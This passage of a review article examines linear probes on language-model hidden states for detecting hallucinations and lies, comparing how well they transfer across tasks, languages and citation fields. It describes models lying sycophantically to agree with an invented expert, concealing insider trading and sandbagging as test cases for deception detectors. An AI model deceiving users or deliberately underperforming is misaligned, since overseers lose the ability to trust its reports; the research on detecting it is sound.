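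With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of possible worlds. The detector receives every possible statement in turn, marked true or false. It goes through the list of possible worlds and adopts the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong world listed before the true world, K, will eventually disagree with a label, so the detector settles on a correct description of K. It then checks more and more of the language model's statements against that description.

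Karbasi and colleagues think these results explain why detectors need examples that experts have marked as wrong. That conclusion is reasonable and fits the experience with small numbers of hallucinated examples, but the theorem supports it only loosely. The impossibility result is a worst case over all collections of possible worlds, and it assumes a detector with no access to hidden states, which might separate true from false statements without any labels. The positive result gives no bound on how many labelled errors are necessary, so it doesn't show whether 50 labelled hallucinations are enough or 5,000 are needed. It also assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label.

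## Transfer from one domain to another

Labelled answers are expensive, so researchers usually train a probe on a few kinds of question and hope that it works on others. Often it doesn't. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements failed on negated and multi-step ones, and a probe trained on RAGTruth did badly on SQuAD. Such failures have led some researchers to conclude that language models have no general representation of truth. There are three main positions:

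- A model has one universal truth direction, and a probe that doesn't transfer has learned something else, such as a shortcut.
- A model has a separate direction for each kind of task, so there is nothing general to find.
- A model has directions of varying generality side by side. Some work on every kind of question, some on a few kinds and some on only one.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the hidden state contains a feature that tracks truth in both domains. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones on every subject. The second is 5 for true statements about geography and −5 for false ones, but on chemistry it is noise with a standard deviation of 5. If a probe's weights are the average hidden state for true geography statements minus the average for false ones, they are (2, 10). This probe separates true from false geography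 statements perfectly, but its AUROC on chemistry is only about 0.52, even though the first number alone would rank every chemistry statement correctly.

### Forty datasets and seven tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for a universal direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, using hidden states from Llama 2 7B Chat. It classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task: short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether each answer was correct. With Mistral 7B, the better of two linear probes reached 77%.

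Accuracy generally increased with the number of tasks in the training data, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This suggests that the single-dataset probe failed because its training data were ambiguous, not because it had too few examples.

An accuracy of 70% is still too low to call the direction universal. When the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets, logistic regression improved from 69% to 79% on average, and from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries. The shared direction also may not represent truth. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so a probe could transfer partly by recognising the model's style. Style is a less likely explanation for the sentence-completion sets, whose wrong endings came from existing multiple-choice options. But the ending of an invented story isn't true or false, so a probe that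 does well on such stories presumably detects whether the ending makes sense.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that truthfulness has separate directions for different tasks. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged the answers. Probes transferred fairly well between general-knowledge datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but poorly to and from biomedical questions and mathematics problems. When they trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, scores dropped substantially for every dataset.

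Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7. They call the pairs with low values nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.2 suggests that two probes have something in common, though not necessarily truth.

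Another test used a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. For most pairs of datasets, the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weak evidence for separate directions, because when several numbers in the hidden state contain the same information, the penalty tends to keep one of them almost arbitrarily.

Their most useful negative result is that a curved boundary didn't solve the transfer problem. They trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a further layer that chose between them for each answer. On an unfamiliar task, the mixture did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they used the unfamiliar task to choose the best settings.

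### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue for directions of varying generality. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as whether Peter Pan can fly
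- ethical, where the model's reply says whether an action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the ethical ones came from an existing dataset. Ying and colleagues then added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with a message from an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. The model lied if it dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers.

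In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label a *true* statement as a lie.

Linear probes on a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the others, and one trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

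The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying should be interpreted differently from the sycophancy score because the labels are reversed. A probe that detected only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that detected only whether the statement fits the request would score close to 1, so a score near 0.5 could come from a mixture of the two. The jointly trained probe has to rank true statements as honest after an ordinary prompt and as lies after the "dishonest person" prompt, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. It may partly detect obedience, which also explained the failures of several lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested. A hallucination detector should detect literal truth, so doing well on these reversed labels is no advantage.

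Probes fail more clearly on sycophantic lying, and training a model as an assistant seems to make the failure worse. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the assistant versions. In two Qwen models, the similarity of the probes' directions followed the same pattern, but only with stronger regularisation.

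Ying and colleagues looked for directions that differ in how many domains they apply to. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another, repeating this until they had five probes. All five worked across domains. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about concealed insider trading. They then also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes still did well on new statements from their own domain, but their accuracy on the other domains was close to chance.

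The second result shows that some directions separate true from false statements in only one domain, but not that those directions represent truth any more than the direction Bürger and colleagues found for statements about cities does. A quirk in the wording of the false logical statements that Gemini generated would give the same result.

Ying and colleagues also added these directions to the hidden states of Llama 8B while it processed factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. As in the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction that works well for detection does not necessarily improve the model's answers.

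### Low cosines between probes that agree

The ordinary cosine treats every direction in the hidden state as equally important, but hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Weights on directions with almost no variation change the cosine without changing the probe's verdicts. Ying and colleagues therefore use a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

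cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Two probes can give similar scores even when the ordinary cosine between their weights is negative. Suppose the hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. Probe A has the weights (1, 2) and probe B has the weights (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6, but their cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92. For a typical hidden state such as (10, 1), probe A gives 12 and probe B gives 8. For (−10, 1), they give −8 and −12. The scores usually have the same sign because the first number contributes most to both.

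The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In Llama 3.3 70B, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 directions. Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine always had an R² of at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.01.

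An R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it sounds. One of the two probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so its scores are close to a copy of the labels. The other probe's correlation with those scores is therefore roughly its correlation r with the labels. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, r determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(√2 r / √(1 − r²))

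For r = 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, this gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie almost on a straight line. This may explain the linear relationship, a question that Ying and colleagues leave to future work. The measure has limited practical use because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those labels can measure the transfer directly.

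The weighted cosine is more useful for reassessing older evidence. The probes for definitional and empirical statements had an ordinary cosine near zero, yet transfer between them was almost perfect, so a low ordinary cosine doesn't show that tasks have separate truth directions. This applies to the cosines that Azizian and colleagues report, to the nearly orthogonal mean shifts that Lee and colleagues found across datasets, and to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), where no two of the three tasks had a cosine above 0.31 in any of five models.

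The ordinary cosine does correlate with transfer. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59, and Lee and colleagues found 0.86, but the second figure comes from only six pairs, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.98. The choice of how to compare the weights also doesn't change the measured failures of transfer.

### What joint training leaves open

Ying and colleagues conclude from the success of joint training that a general truth direction exists. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven of their tasks. It did only slightly worse than separate probes for each task, and about as well as a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights together. But Azizian and colleagues treat this as evidence for separate directions, because overlapping directions would interfere when added.

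A probe trained jointly on several domains can classify all of them well even if they share no truth direction. Suppose the hidden state has four numbers, and each of four domains encodes truth in a different one while the other three stay at zero. A probe trained on the first three domains can have the weights (1, 1, 1, 0), which combine the three domain-specific directions and classify all three domains perfectly. On the fourth domain, the probe gives every statement a score of zero, so it can't separate true statements from false ones.

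This explanation is somewhat less convincing when there are more domains, because noise adds up. Suppose each of seven domains has its own probe with an AUROC of 0.98, and the probes' outputs have independent noise of the same size. Adding the outputs with equal weights lowers the AUROC in each domain to about 0.78, because the other six probes contribute only noise. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues had no such loss. This is modest evidence that some of its domains share a direction, though a probe with thousands of numbers to choose from can often cancel the noise without one.

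Leaving a whole domain out of training tests transfer directly, and the results vary with the domain. Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on three unfamiliar kinds of task, while Azizian and colleagues found large losses on all seven of theirs. The probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.62 on sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B. The joint probe did only about as well as the best single-domain probe on existing deception tests, such as the one on insider trading, which don't appear to have been in its training data. Training on more domains therefore added little there. Ying and colleagues themselves warn that new kinds of deception may escape a detector trained on many others.

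Overall, the evidence favours directions of varying generality over a separate direction for each task or a single universal one. Near-perfect transfer between five kinds of truth is hard to reconcile with task-specific directions, and no one has shown a direction that works well on every unfamiliar domain. The studies also differ in method, which may partly explain their disagreement. Ying and colleagues chose a middle layer of a 70B model because probes transferred well there, and they mostly used short statements written in advance. Azizian and colleagues used late layers of much smaller models and tested probes on the models' own answers.

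### Parts of a citation

A probe can fail to transfer even between fields of the same reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references on computer science topics, then checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a bibliographic database and, in doubtful cases, the web. For Qwen2.5-32B, they trained a linear probe on the tokens of each field to detect whether that field was wrong. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. Errors in the authors and errors in the year seem to have little in common inside the model, although both are failures to recall the same paper.

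Another possible explanation for the failure to transfer is that the probes recognise particular words, such as the names of much-cited authors or the years that the model tends to get wrong. The probe for the year was most accurate at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.83, where the model has had little opportunity to compare a year with the title it belongs to. The probe for the authors never fell below 0.89 at any layer. Chen and colleagues kept each topic entirely in the training set or the test set, but the same names and years can occur under many topics. Such clues can't transfer from one field to another, so the failure is little evidence about whether the model has a general truth direction. A probe trained on four fields and tested on the fifth would be a better test.

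The separation also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-Small-24B, transfer between fields was noticeably higher.

### The same question in another language

Translation changes the wording of a question but not the fact it asks about. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared English with German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They asked four Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for facts such as the capital of a county. They also used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The detector was a small MLP that read the last layer at the first token of the answer. The table gives average AUROCs for the version that used the output of the attention module:

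| Questions | Training language | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Same as test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Capitals | English | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Capitals | All five | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Science, multiple choice | Same as test | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – |
| Science, multiple choice | English | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| Science, multiple choice | All four | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | – |

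The models themselves did much worse in languages with less training text. On capitals, their accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English. The performance of detectors trained and tested in the same language fell far less, so the hidden states still contained much information about errors. Detectors trained only in English mostly failed to use this information on capitals.

The detector may transfer poorly between languages because it reads the last layer, which the model converts directly into scores for the next token. The hidden states there probably depend heavily on which word comes next. The multiple-choice results support this explanation. The first token of the answer is a letter from A to D in every language, and training on English lowered performance by only 0.02 to 0.07. On capitals, where the first token belongs to a word in the language of the question, the drop was 0.12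 to 0.18. A detector at a middle layer might therefore transfer better. Differences in script can't be the whole explanation, since German uses the same alphabet as English and performance on it still fell by 0.12.

Training on all five languages together restored nearly the full score. But as with joint training across kinds of truth, every test language was also in the training data. Training on four languages and testing on the fifth, such as Urdu, would show whether the detector works in a new language.

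### More varied data, fewer components or new labels

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a first remedy is to label more kinds of question instead of more examples of each. A few dozen datasets with ten examples each need only a few hundred labels. The remedy's success depends on whether the added data resemble the intended use. In the experiments by Azizian and colleagues, training on six fairly varied tasks still didn't prepare a probe for the seventh.

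Another approach is to keep the training data and restrict what the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive. They tested them on three other kinds of deception, including a report that conceals insider trading and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They first reduced the hidden states to 100 principal components, which are the directions along which the training examples vary most. Then they looked for a small subset of these components on which a probe would transfer:

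| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row comes from a search that added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the test domain, and stopped after about 15. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing dataset, so that dataset contained enough information to learn a direction that transfers. The full probe had evidently put too much weight on other features. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not improve the result, which fits this explanation.

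The search needs labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those can train a probe on them directly, so the search isn't a remedy in itself. The method in the second row needs no such labels. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component, describe the difference and rate how well it would apply to other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the search on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Both results come from one model and one training dataset, and they concern deception rather than hallucination. A useful test for hallucinations would be whether a language model can recognise and exclude components that track length, topic or task.

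The remaining remedy is to label some answers from the new domain. The number needed depends on how the probe fails. If it still ranks answers correctly, only its threshold needs to change. In *HalluScan* (2026), thresholds failed to transfer mainly because the hallucination rate was 93% on science questions and 2.5% on common-sense ones. But if the AUROC is near 0.5, the probe ranks answers little better than chance, so it needs new weights rather than a new threshold.

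*RAGScope* reports that the trained version of its detector failed to rank answers reliably on new sources. When the training and test answers came from the same mixture of sources in HaluBench, the detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When each source was held out in turn, its average AUROC was 0.466, worse than the 0.644 of a simple, untrained score that counted the answer's words missing from the source text. Training on 25 labelled answers from each new source raised the detector's AUROC to 0.639, about the same as the simple score.

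A small labelled sample from the new domain is more useful for showing that a detector fails there than for retraining it. On RAGTruth, the detector in *RAGScope* had a held-out AUROC of 0.218, so it ranked most pairs of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers the wrong way round. With 25 labelled answers, about half of them hallucinated, guessing typically gives an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, so a user who saw a score near 0.22 could discover the reversal before relying on the detector. Learning a better direction takes more data. Even with 500 examples from the new dataset, the probes of Lee and colleagues performed well below those trained on the full dataset. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), which studied individual units in the network instead of whole hidden states, also concludes that each new domain needs its own labels and a retrained classifier.

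Without labels from the new domain, a cautious threshold can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe accepts, but it can also reject more correct ones. Azizian and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which uses labelled answers from other tasks to set a threshold that should keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below a chosen limit, here 30%. The guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the labelled ones. An ordinary probe accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Standard conformal prediction lowered these figures to 25% and 47%. A version designed for several tasks lowered them to 9% and 23%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary probe.
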